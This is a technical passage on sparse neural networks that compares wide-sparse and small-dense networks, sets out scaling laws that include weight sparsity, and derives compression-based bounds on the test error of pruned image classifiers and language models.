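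Results for a classifier should include at least the accuracy for each class and the number of test examples in it. A class with 100 test images and 80% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so small changes in a rare class are weak evidence without more images or repeated runs. Results on corrupted images should list accuracy separately for each type of corruption, because an average can hide a large drop on one type.

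A language model should be scored separately on recall from memory, use of the prompt and multi-step problems, because these abilities fail at different levels of sparsity. Results on reasoning tests should also include the share of answers finished within the token limit and their average length.

Either report should count flips in both directions and, for comparison, the flips between two dense networks trained separately. How much flips matter depends on what the pruned network is for. Someone who only wants to use it can accept flips if it does as well as the dense network on every kind of input that matters. For someone studying it to explain the dense network it came from, every flip matters because the two networks behave differently on that example, even if the pruned network gets it right.

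## Networks of different sizes with the same number of nonzero weights

Pruning reduces a network's number of nonzero weights and raises its sparsity at the same time, so a pruning experiment cannot easily separate the two effects. Another approach is to enlarge the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. A dense layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 nonzero weights. A layer with 200 of each has 40,000 weights, and if three quarters of them are zero, it also has 10,000 nonzero weights. If the larger layer does better, the zeros have helped, because both layers have the same number of nonzero weights.

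### Widening a network without adding weights

Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, tested this with ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights. They measured width by the number of channels (separate feature maps) in the first layer, and widened the later layers in proportion. Before training, they fixed randomly chosen weights at zero until 11.7 million were left, starting with the largest layers, so the small layers lost few or none. They also trained a dense network of each width. The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet.

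| Width | Dense network (weights) | Sparse network, 11.7 million weights | Density of the sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.0% (11.7 million) | – | – |
| 90 | 69.1% (22.8 million) | 69.6% | 51% |
| 128 | 70.2% (45.7 million) | 70.0% | 26% |
| 181 | 70.9% (90.7 million) | 70.7% | 13% |
| 256 | 71.9% (180.6 million) | 70.5% | 6% |

At width 181, the sparse network scores 2.6 points higher than a smaller dense network with the same number of nonzero weights. A dense network of width 181 has nearly eight times as many weights and scores 2.9 points higher than the smaller one. Increasing the width to 256 further improves the dense network but not the sparse one.

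Each figure comes from a single run. When Golubeva and colleagues repeated two of the runs, accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, so the gain from widening is clear, but the final drop of 0.1 points could be noise. Better evidence that too much widening lowers accuracy is that training accuracy starts to fall at about the same width. The very sparse networks had trouble fitting even the training images, which is a different problem from the memorised errors that cause sparse double descent.

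The same pattern appeared on three smaller image datasets, in networks with 180,000 to 11 million weights. Networks that could fit their training images perfectly improved, but the gains were largest for small networks that could not.

These results seem to conflict with the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier, in which a fixed random mask did worse than a small dense network. The placement of the zeros may explain the difference. RigL did better on ResNet-50 when it kept more weights in the small layers, and Golubeva and colleagues got their best results with a rule that spares small layers. The networks and training schedules also differed, so this comparison cannot establish the reason.

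The effect is larger in a much smaller network. A dense network with one hidden layer and 3,970 weights has only five hidden neurons, and it classified about 90% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Networks with the same number of nonzero weights but 80 or 160 hidden neurons reached 96.3%, at densities of about 6% and 3%. They did best when most of the zeros were in the first layer and the output layer was more than 80% dense.

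Golubeva and colleagues repeated this without the ReLU function, which makes the whole network linear. Accuracy still rose, to 92.7% with 40 hidden neurons. They conclude that the improvement cannot be due only to wide ReLU networks being able to compute more functions. But a linear network with five hidden neurons can pass only five numbers to its ten outputs, so widening it also lets it compute more functions.

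### When each neuron has too few connections

In *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration*, Dey, Huang and colleagues (2018) had already compared "large and sparse" networks with "small and dense" ones. They also fixed the mask before training, but gave every neuron in a layer the same number of connections. Three of their MNIST networks had three hidden layers and about 11,500 parameters each.

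| Neurons in each hidden layer | Overall density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | Worse than the network with 112 |
| 112 | 9.8% | Best of the three |
| 224 | 4% | Worse than the network with 112 |

In the largest network, a neuron in the second or third hidden layer receives signals from only 6 of the 224 neurons in the layer before it. Accuracy suffers when a layer's density falls below a certain level, which Dey and colleagues call its critical density and which varies with the task. On a set of news articles, the larger, sparser networks did better at moderate densities but worse at very low ones.

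Golubeva and colleagues offer a partial theory of this trade-off. Networks with infinitely many neurons are easier to analyse than finite ones, and their behaviour depends on a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. Golubeva and colleagues conjecture that a finite network does best when its kernel before training is close to the infinite network's. For one hidden layer with n neurons, d inputs and density p, they estimate the average squared distance between the two kernels as

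(1/4d) × [¼(1/√p − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²)].

Widening the network shrinks the last term, because random differences between neurons average out, but lowering the density increases the first term, because each neuron receives fewer inputs. If np is constant, which keeps the number of weights roughly constant, the distance is smallest at a density of about √(np/4d).

The experiment used a network with 784 inputs and as many weights as a dense network with eight hidden neurons. For this network, the formula gives a density of about 5% and a width of about 160. Test accuracy peaked near the width with the smallest kernel distance. This supports the conjecture, but only for one small network trained on 2,048 images.

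### A scaling law with sparsity in it

In all these experiments the mask was fixed before training and the datasets were small by current standards. Frantar and colleagues studied networks that learn their masks from far more data. Their 2023 paper introduced the first scaling law for weight sparsity. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Theirs is

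L(S, N, D) = (a_S(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) × (1/N)^(b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c.

L is the loss on held-out data, S is the sparsity, N is the number of nonzero weights, and D is the amount of training data, in tokens or images. The other symbols are constants. The values below are for T5, a language model that learns by filling in missing words.

| Constant | What it controls | Value for T5 |
|---|---|---|
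| a_S and b_S | How much zeros lower the loss, and how soon the benefit runs out | 16.8 and 0.722 |
| c_S | The part of the size term that zeros cannot remove | 45.0 |
| b_N | How fast the loss falls as nonzero weights are added | 0.245 |
| a_D and b_D | How fast the loss falls with more data | 690 million and 0.203 |
| c | The loss that remains with unlimited weights and data | 0.651 |

Frantar and colleagues trained 48 T5 models on web text, one for each combination of four numbers of nonzero weights (1.3 to 85 million), three training lengths (up to about 65 billion tokens) and four sparsities (0%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%). They also trained 112 vision transformers on up to 1.8 billion images, with seven numbers of nonzero weights (0.66 to 42.4 million), four training lengths and the same sparsities. Every sparse model started dense, and they removed its smallest weights during the middle half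 of training.

The shape of the formula comes from the T5 results. When Frantar and colleagues plotted loss against nonzero count on logarithmic scales, each sparsity level gave a nearly straight line, and the lines were almost parallel. At the same nonzero count, sparser models had lower loss, but each further increase in sparsity helped less. Longer training shifted all the lines down without changing the pattern. The formula therefore lets sparsity change the size term but not the data term.

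To test the formula, they pruned a model with 2.3 billion weights to 75% sparsity. The pruned model had almost seven times as many nonzero weights as any model used to fit the formula, and its loss was close to the prediction.

### How large a dense model equals a 75% sparse one

At 75% sparsity, (1 − S)^(b_S) is 0.25^0.722, or 0.368. The first bracket in the formula is then 16.8 × 0.368 + 45.0 = 51.2, compared with 16.8 + 45.0 = 61.8 for a dense model. To lower its loss by the same amount, a dense model would need (61.8/51.2)^(1/0.245) = 2.16 times as many weights. This calculation doesn't use N or D, so the multiplier is the same for every model size and amount of data.

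The next table applies the formula to models trained on 65 billion tokens.

| Model | Nonzero weights | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 million | 2.24 |
| 75% sparse | 10 million | 2.03 |
| Dense | 21.6 million | 2.03 |
| Dense parent of the sparse model | 40 million | 1.90 |

Like the image model described earlier, the sparse model performs better than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights but worse than its parent. Matching the parent would take more nonzero weights or more data.

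The T5 multiplier is 1.59 at 50% sparsity and 2.63 at 87.5%. As the sparsity approaches 100%, the bracket approaches 45.0 and the multiplier approaches 3.65. According to the formula, a sparse network can therefore do no better than a dense one with 3.65 times as many nonzero weights. In practice the limit may be lower, since Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when only one weight in 64 was left.

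The benefit also depends on where the zeros can go. The multiplier was 1.56 with two zeros in every four weights (the 2:4 pattern) and 1.62 with three in every four. It was 2.16 when three quarters of the weights were zero but the zeros could be in any position.

### Fair comparisons and the optimal sparsity

Frantar and colleagues propose that a fair test should compare sparse and dense models with the same number of nonzero weights and the same training computation. Older pruning papers often compared models without matching their sizes, because an ordinary image classifier shrunk to a tenth of its size performed poorly anyway.

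The optimal sparsity is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of nonzero weights and a fixed amount of training computation. Higher sparsity is not always better, because a sparser model takes more computation per token to train. A 75% sparse model has to start with 40 million weights to finish with 10 million nonzero ones. If the software skips every zero as soon as it appears, training this model on the schedule that Frantar and colleagues used takes on average 2.1 times as much computation per token as training a dense model with 10 million weights. Otherwise it takes four times as much.

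For the same computation, the sparse model therefore trains on less than half as much data, or only a quarter as much if the software can't skip zeros. This matters a great deal in a short training run but little in a long one, where extra data no longer lowers the loss much. For 10 million nonzero weights, the T5 constants imply that the 75% sparse model overtakes the dense one once there is enough computation to train the dense model on about 240 million tokens, or 6.7 billion if the software can't skip zeros.

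Researchers often express training length relative to the Chinchilla point, the amount of data at which a dense model of a given size makes the best use of its training computation. The name comes from a 2022 language model. Developers often train far beyond this point because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The table shows how far beyond the Chinchilla point 50% sparsity becomes optimal.

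| | Software skips zeros | Software does not skip zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Less than 2 times | About 5 times |
| T5 | Less than 3 times | About 70 times |

Frantar and colleagues calculate that Llama2-7B was trained for about 14 times the Chinchilla amount. If the T5 figures applied to that model, 50% sparsity would have been worthwhile only with software that could skip the zeros.

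The answer also changes if a well-trained dense model already exists. Frantar and colleagues pruned three vision transformers already trained on 16 billion images. Training 50% or 75% sparse models from scratch to the same loss would have taken four to five times as much data as the pruning did, but only about a quarter of the data used for the original training and pruning combined.

### Newer estimates of the multiplier

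Frantar, Evci and colleagues (*Compression Scaling Laws*, 2025) repeated the measurement on Llama-type models, which predict the next token and are closer to current language models than T5 is. They used a simpler formula, which multiplies the total number of weights, zeros included, by a constant to give the size of a dense model that performs equally well. The constant was 0.871 at 50% sparsity and 0.622 at 75%, so a model with 40 million weights, 10 million of them nonzero, performs like a dense one with 24.9 million. Per nonzero weight, the multipliers are 1.74 and 2.49, somewhat higher than in 2023. They suggest that better-tuned training explains the difference.

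Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, asked whether the constant can be predicted without training a separate set of models for every sparsity. They took random numbers from a normal distribution, compressed them in the same way as the weights, and measured the average squared error. Setting the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero removes only 7% of the numbers' sum of squares, while setting the smallest three quarters to zero removes 28%. This helps explain why removing half the weights harms the Llama-type models so little, and why going from 50% to 75% does more harm.

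Panferov and colleagues trained models with 30 to 200 million weights. Their formula based on this error fitted the sparse runs slightly better than the 2023 law, and almost as well as a formula with a separate constant for each sparsity.

### Weights that are present only during training

A model that becomes sparse during training has more nonzero weights at the start than at the end. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin and colleagues propose that the loss depends on the average number over the whole of training. They use the standard scaling law for dense models,

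L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

but replace the fixed size N with this average. The formula has no separate term for sparsity.

They fitted it to 30 runs, with three starting sizes from 58 to 468 million weights, two training lengths and five sparsities from 0% to 80%. On average, the predicted loss was off by 0.016. The error was smallest for dense models, at 0.007, and largest at 60% sparsity, at 0.03.

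Under their schedule, a model that ends at 80% sparsity keeps, on average, about 40% of its starting weights during training. If it starts with 100 million weights, it finishes with 20 million and should match a dense model with 40 million. The multiplier is therefore 2, compared with 2.3 from the T5 formula at the same sparsity.

Jin and colleagues also trained a larger pair of models on 144 billion tokens. The sparse model started with 1.14 billion weights and lost half of them during training, while the dense model kept a fixed number equal to the sparse model's average over training. The sparse model's final loss was 2.44 and the dense model's was 2.46, although the dense model ended with 1.34 times as many weights. On five tests of language and reasoning, the sparse model averaged 42.42% and the dense model 42.45%. The differences on individual tests were larger, with the sparse model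 1.9 points better at predicting the last word of a passage and 1.6 points worse on the harder set of school science questions.

If performance depends on the average number of nonzero weights during training, a sparse model does better than a small dense one because of weights it had earlier in training, and the zeros in the finished model contribute nothing. This cannot be true of all sparse networks. Golubeva and colleagues' networks all had the same number of nonzero weights throughout training, so their averages were equal, but the wider ones still did better. Jin and colleagues' rule may hold for models that start dense and become sparse, the only kind they tested.

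### Training repeatedly on the same text

All the scaling laws so far assume that a model is trained on new text throughout. Frantar and colleagues suggested in 2023 that sparsity might be especially useful when data are limited and must be repeated. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with about 500 training runs.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-type models on samples of 520 million, 1.3 billion and 2.6 billion tokens from the same collection of web text that T5 used. They trained each model for 1 to 16 passes over its sample, so the longest runs processed 41.6 billion tokens. Each model had one of seven numbers of nonzero weights, from 15 million to 960 million, and a sparsity of 0%, 50%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75%. To save computation, they left out the highest sparsities for the largest models. Unlike the models of Frantar and colleagues, theirs were sparse from the start. The number of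 nonzero weights stayed constant during training, but the mask changed which weights were nonzero.

In training with one pass over the data and a fixed number of nonzero weights, raising the sparsity at first lowered the loss. At higher sparsities the loss kept falling in the smallest models, but in the others it levelled off or rose slightly, giving a shallow U-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because a sparser model with the same number of nonzero weights has more places to put them, and a small sample of text does not contain enough information to make use of all those places.

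The next table shows how many weights in a dense network are equivalent to one nonzero weight in a sparse network, for each set of experiments. The last row follows from the constants that Wu and colleagues fitted to their single-pass runs.

| | 50% sparse | 75% sparse | 87.5% sparse | 93.75% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues, 2023, text | 1.59 | 2.16 | 2.63 | – |
| Frantar and colleagues, 2023, images | 1.60 | 2.17 | 2.63 | – |
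| Frantar and colleagues, 2025, text | 1.74 | 2.49 | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026, text | 1.62 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 2.24 |

The estimates at 50% sparsity are close, even though the models and the methods for choosing masks differ. At higher sparsities, the benefit flattens sooner in Wu and colleagues' models. Their formula for a single pass through the text reaches its lowest loss at about 96% sparsity, which is higher than any they tested, so the rise in loss that completes the U-shape is weak unless the text is repeated.

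### How much a repeated token is worth

A second pass over the same text teaches a model less than new text would. Wu and colleagues describe this with a formula from earlier work on dense models. If a model makes k further passes after the first, the text it has seen is worth

1 + R(1 − e^(−k/R))

passes over new text. The constant R controls how quickly repetition stops helping. However many passes the model makes, the repeats are never worth more than R passes over new text. Wu and colleagues found that R is 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity.

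| Passes over the text | 1 | 4 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a dense model | 1 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Value for a 50% sparse model | 1 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The difference is small after four passes and substantial after sixteen. On the fitted curve, R peaks at about 66% sparsity and then falls slightly.

A similar constant limits the value of extra weights when the amount of text is fixed. It is 11.1 for dense models, rises to 14.7 at 34% sparsity, and drops to 3.6 at 93.75%. (The paper's appendix swaps the two constants' dense values.) Very sparse models therefore benefit from repeated text but gain little from additional nonzero weights, which is why moderate sparsity does best.

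Wu and colleagues suggest that dense training repeatedly updates the same weights on the same text, while sparse training with a changing mask spreads the updates over more weights. They acknowledge that their formula describes the results without explaining them. When they tested it on larger models not used to fit it, it accounted for 91% of the variation in loss, compared with 98% for the fitted runs.

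Sparse models should therefore train for longer. With 1.3 billion distinct tokens and about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the best dense model had roughly 2 billion weights and trained for 8 passes over the data, while the best 50% sparse model had about 1 billion nonzero weights and trained for 12.

### Two kinds of optimum and an eightfold saving

Wu and colleagues define two optimal sparsities for a given amount of distinct text. The loss-optimal sparsity, which gives the lowest loss when computation is unlimited, stayed between 45% and 50% for 1.3, 13 and 130 billion distinct tokens. The compute-optimal sparsity, which lets a sparse model match the best dense model with the least computation, was about 60% for 1.3 billion tokens and about 70% for the two larger amounts.

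| Distinct tokens | Best dense model | Nonzero weights in the sparse model that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion weights | 0.68 billion |
| 13 billion | 27 billion weights | 6.9 billion |
| 130 billion | 320 billion weights | 71 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The samples in the main runs had at most 2.6 billion tokens, and the largest model Wu and colleagues used to check the formula had 7.68 billion weights, including zeros.

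The eightfold saving in training computation mentioned earlier comes from the first row. The sparse model has 3.8 times fewer nonzero weights, so it must also process roughly half as many tokens. When Wu and colleagues refitted the formula, leaving out one sparsity at a time, the saving for the three amounts of text ranged from sevenfold to elevenfold.

This count includes only the operations that involve nonzero weights. Ordinary hardware also performs the multiplications by zero, so a model at 60% sparsity uses 2.5 times as much computation as counted, and the saving shrinks from eightfold to about threefold.

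The saving also depends on the target loss. In the formula, extra passes and extra dense weights help less and less but never stop helping. The lowest dense loss is therefore a limit that no actual model reaches, and getting very close to it takes an enormous amount of computation. If the target were slightly higher, the dense model would need far less computation, and the sparse model's advantage would probably be smaller.

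Comparisons with a dense parent are less clear, because the paper reports two different perplexities for the sparse model. A table in the appendix gives 17.40 for a dense model with 1.92 billion weights and 17.19 for a 75% sparse version of it, both trained on 5.2 billion tokens. That would make the sparse model slightly better with a quarter of the nonzero weights. But the text beside the table gives the sparse model's perplexity as 18.15, which would make it worse.

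### Whether the loss reaches a plateau

The iris classifier's test loss stopped improving at about five nonzero parameters. None of the scaling laws for loss on new text has such a point. In the T5 formula, doubling the number of nonzero weights lowers the size term by 16%, whatever the model's size and sparsity, so each doubling lowers the predicted loss by less than the one before. At 75% sparsity, going from 10 to 20 million nonzero weights lowers the predicted loss by 0.15, and going from 1 to 2 billion lowers it by 0.05.

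With a fixed amount of training text, the gains from adding weights level off. The formula of Wu and colleagues puts an upper limit on those gains, and sparsity changes that limit. Classifying iris flowers is an extreme case, because there are only 120 training examples and three parameters can nearly solve the task. The number of weights needed therefore depends at least as much on the data as on the network.

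These laws predict average loss, so they may not reflect the uneven damage that pruning does to facts and long calculations. They also cover sparsities only up to 93.75%, while researchers have built language models at 99.9% sparsity to make them easier to understand, which left them somewhat less capable.

Within that range, sparsity reduces the number of nonzero weights needed for a given loss by a modest factor. A 75% sparse model needs a little under half as many as a dense model with the same loss, so someone who had to explain every nonzero weight would have about half as much to explain. The T5 limit of 3.65 means that adding more zeros could never reduce the work to less than about a quarter of that for the dense model. Any larger benefit would have to come from sparse weights being easier to understand individually.

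## Guarantees on test error computed from a compressed network

The comparisons so far relied on test data, but one can also prove an upper limit on a network's test error using only its training error and the length of its description. Test error here means the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source as the training data. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck. A very sparse network has a short description, so if it fits its training data, there is reason to expect it to generalise.

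### Why a short description limits the error

If someone chooses a network before seeing any of the n training examples, each example is a fair test of it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, implies that the test error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). With 60,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that the test error is at most half a percentage point above the training error.

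This reasoning fails for a trained network because training uses the examples to select the network. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and picking that person out afterwards doesn't show that they have any skill. The remedy is a guarantee that holds for every network training could have selected.

If K bits are enough to describe any of these networks, there are at most 2^K of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the union bound. So the probability that any of the networks has a test error t or more above its training error is at most 2^K × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number d and solving for t gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − d,

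test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)).

The code, meaning the rule that translates bits into networks, must not depend on the training data, because otherwise a single bit could stand for whatever network training produced. Descriptions can differ in length. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove a version in which each network gets a share of d. A network with a K-bit description can get d/2^K, and the shares add up to at most d as long as no description is the beginning of another.

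The added term depends almost entirely on the ratio of bits to examples. It is 0.59 at one bit per example and falls to 0.1 at about 35 examples per bit.

### The bit cost of a mask

A pruned network's description must list which s of the N weights are nonzero, which takes log2(N choose s) bits, and give their values. For the iris classifier with five nonzero parameters out of fifteen, there are 3,003 possible choices, so the list takes 11.6 bits. If 4 bits are enough for each value, the total is 31.6 bits, and with 120 training flowers the added term is 0.32. Keeping all fifteen parameters takes 60 bits and raises the term to 0.43, so sparsity helps only a little here.

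It helps far more in LeNet-300-100, the 266,200-weight digit classifier from the lottery ticket experiments. The table's figures are for 60,000 training images and d = 0.05, and exclude biases.

| Nonzero weights | Bits per value | Bits for the mask | Bits for the values | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 9,500 | 4,000 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 35,800 | 20,000 | 0.57 |
| 9,500 | 4 | 59,100 | 38,000 | 0.75 |
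| 266,200 (dense) | 4 | 0 | 1.06 million | 2.5 |
| 266,200 (dense) | 32 | 0 | 8.5 million | 7.0 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bounds in the dense rows guarantee nothing. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate from random guessing, which is 90% for ten digits. Even if the pruned network labels every training image correctly, its bound is vacuous unless the network has fewer than about 14,600 nonzero weights.

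In all the sparse rows, the mask takes more bits than the values. With 5,000 nonzero weights, each one takes about 7 bits to locate and 4 to give its value. With 1,000, each takes 9.5 bits to locate. A small dense network with 5,000 weights needs no mask, so its added term would be only 0.34. The same is true of a network with 5,000 nonzero weights whose mask is chosen at random before seeing the data, as Golubeva and colleagues did. Among networks with the same number of nonzero weights, a mask found by pruning therefore improves the guarantee only if it lowers the training error enough to make up for the extra bits.

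The bound is also very loose. Frankle and Carbin's networks with about 9,500 weights were about as accurate as the dense one, which mislabelled 2% of the test images, but the formula guarantees only an error below 75%. Cutting the number of weights to 1,000 would shrink the added term but probably raise the training error, so the network with the best guarantee may not be the most accurate.

An ordinary test set gives a much better guarantee than compression does. With 10,000 images kept out of training, we can be 95% confident that the true error of a network, sparse or dense, is at most 1.2 percentage points above its measured error. We study description length to explain why networks generalise.

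### Guarantees for pruned image classifiers

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) looked for the property that makes trained networks compressible. They added noise to the signals in one layer of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it faded quickly in later layers. If later layers suppress small errors, each layer can be replaced by a rougher version that takes fewer numbers to describe.

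Arora and colleagues approximate each layer's weights as a combination of fixed random matrices, rather than setting weights to zero, and count how many numbers the combination needs. For several later layers, this count was 1% to 3% of the number of weights, but for two early layers it was four to six times the number of weights. The counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show which layers are compressible but do not give a percentage for the test error.

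In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) did obtain percentage bounds on test error, using pruning. They kept 1.5% of the 431,000 weights in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, and rounded each to 4 bits. The compressed description took 8.1 KiB (one KiB is 8,192 bits). The weight values took about 3.2 KiB of that, so the mask again took up more than half.

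For 8.1 KiB, the formula above gives an added term of 0.62. Zhou and colleagues guaranteed an error below 46%, partly by using a tighter inequality than Hoeffding's. They also added random noise to the nonzero weights, which barely changed the accuracy. The weights were therefore more precise than necessary, which let Zhou and colleagues subtract 1.9 KiB from the description. Strictly, the guarantee applies to the network with noise.

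"Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale" gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. It pruned 67% of the weights of MobileNet, a compact network, and reached an effective size of 350 KiB. With 1.2 million training images, this guaranteed an error below 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. The pruned network's measured error was only about 40%. The simple formula would have given a bound above 100%.

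### Short descriptions without zeros

A description may refer to anything that does not depend on the training data, including a long list of random numbers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, used this to replace pruning. They trained networks of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ is the full list of weights, θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a much shorter list of adjustable numbers. Anyone with the same random numbers can rebuild θ from w, so only w adds to the description. They also rounded w to a few levels during training and gave the most common levels the shortest codes.

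The table compares the guaranteed limits on test error. The CIFAR figures for pruning come from Lotfi and colleagues' comparison with earlier work.

| Dataset | Guessing | Pruning (Zhou and colleagues) | Random matrix (Lotfi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The LeNet-5 description for MNIST shrank from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB. At that size, a pruned LeNet-5 with 4-bit values could have at most about 200 nonzero weights. The network trained with the random matrix can have almost no zeros, because adding Pw to a random starting point rarely gives exactly zero. Zeros shorten a description, but rounding and shared random numbers can shorten it more, so later work measures how far a network can be compressed instead of counting its weights.

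A short description of this kind is little help in understanding the network. A computer has to expand it into hundreds of thousands of weights before the network can label an image, and there are no zeros to ignore.

Lotfi and colleagues also report much lower limits, such as 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet, from a method that uses part of the training data to choose the starting network. They argue that these limits explain little, because the starting network already does well and the rest of the data then works much like an ordinary test set.

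### Why memorised labels take many bits

The argument must not guarantee low test error for a network that has memorised random labels. Zhou and colleagues pruned 56-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. They could remove half the weights from every network with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. As they removed more weights, the networks trained on more random labels lost accuracy on the training data sooner. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled all the labels in 2022, their upper bound on test error was 100% however many adjustable parameters they allowed.

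With ten equally likely labels, a list of random labels contains log2(10), or 3.3, bits per image. A network that reproduces the list must usually have a description at least that long, since otherwise storing the network would be a way to store the list in fewer bits. At 3.3 bits per image, the bound adds 1.07 to the training error, which makes it vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Real labels follow patterns, and a network can use one pattern for many images without storing each label separately.

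### From documents to tokens

Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss and independent examples, but a language model's loss on a single token has no upper limit, and the tokens in a document are not independent of one another. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a fixed minimum. They counted each document as one example to avoid assuming that its tokens are independent.

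When whole documents rather than single tokens count as the independent examples, there are far fewer examples, so the network's compressed description has to be very short. "Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token for a compressed version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, compared with 15.62 for guessing. It also guaranteed that the model would predict the next token wrongly at most 96.41% of the time. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but they applied to a model trained in a heavily compressed form, which often wrote ungrammatical text. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 small, for which the same method gave a limit of 70.76 bits.

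Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as a data point, using an inequality that allows tokens to depend on earlier ones. Their 1.2 trillion tokens of text were enough for guarantees on existing LLaMA2 models compressed only by rounding the weights to 2 bits. The two middle columns below are rough calculations from the number of weights, and the last column is their result.

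| Model | Description bits per token | Added term | Limit on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 0.012 | 0.06 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion weights | 0.022 | 0.09 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion weights | 0.117 | 0.20 | 58.3% |

The model with 70 billion weights predicts the text best, but its longer description gives it the weakest guarantee. None of these models is sparse. Their guarantees are useful because the training text has many more tokens than their descriptions have bits.

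However, the guarantee covers only passages in the training text, with the next token sampled again, and does not bound the error on new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting the resampled tokens still requires generalisation, since many different tokens could plausibly follow most passages.

They also trained small models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much faster than the formula-generated ones. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that pruned language models lose facts before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt.

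### Larger models and fine-tuned models

Developers usually train larger models on more text. At the Chinchilla point, models of any size have about 20 training tokens per weight, so if each weight takes a fixed number of bits to store, the number of bits per training token is also constant. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) use this in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* to explain why larger models need not have a larger gap between training and test loss.

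In a worked example with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap between training and test loss is at most about 1.8, measured with natural logarithms. The training loss is about 2, and guessing gives a loss of about 11. On the Pythia models, with 4 bits per weight, the bound improved with model size because the loss of larger models varied less from token to token and rounding their weights raised it less. The evaluation left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not round properly.

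Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes from its training text. Over the course of training, they added up how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss on the same token. The total grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights stored only about twice as much information. This suggests that large models have much shorter descriptions. For the models they tested, though, counting bits per weight gave a better bound, and they expect that to change only at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

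*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features in a model's internal signals instead of counting weights. For GPT-2 small, it reports about 24,000 active features and an upper limit on test error of 14.84 bits, barely below the 15.62 bits for guessing. With less data to calibrate the method, the limit rose to 20.11 bits.

The tightest recent results cover only the last stage of training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 4 billion weights on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. They treated the starting model as given, so the description only had to contain the changes to it.

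One method first trains a less restricted teacher network, then distils it into a student with very few adjustable numbers, rounded to five levels. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Across four kinds of task, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6% to 11% of its own measured accuracy.

These guarantees do not explain why the original model generalises. They also hold only if the original model does not depend on the training tasks. Many of the tasks come from public collections, and this condition would fail if the model had already been trained on them.

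### The compressed network and its parent

A guarantee for a pruned network does not automatically apply to the dense network it came from. Arora and colleagues (2018) stated this limitation, which matters because they wanted to explain why the original networks generalise. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2018 bounds to the original networks.

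*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a more practical way to bound the original network's error using its compressed version. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either the compressed network makes one too or the two disagree. The original network's error rate is therefore at most the compressed network's error rate plus the rate at which they disagree, and measuring disagreement requires no labels.

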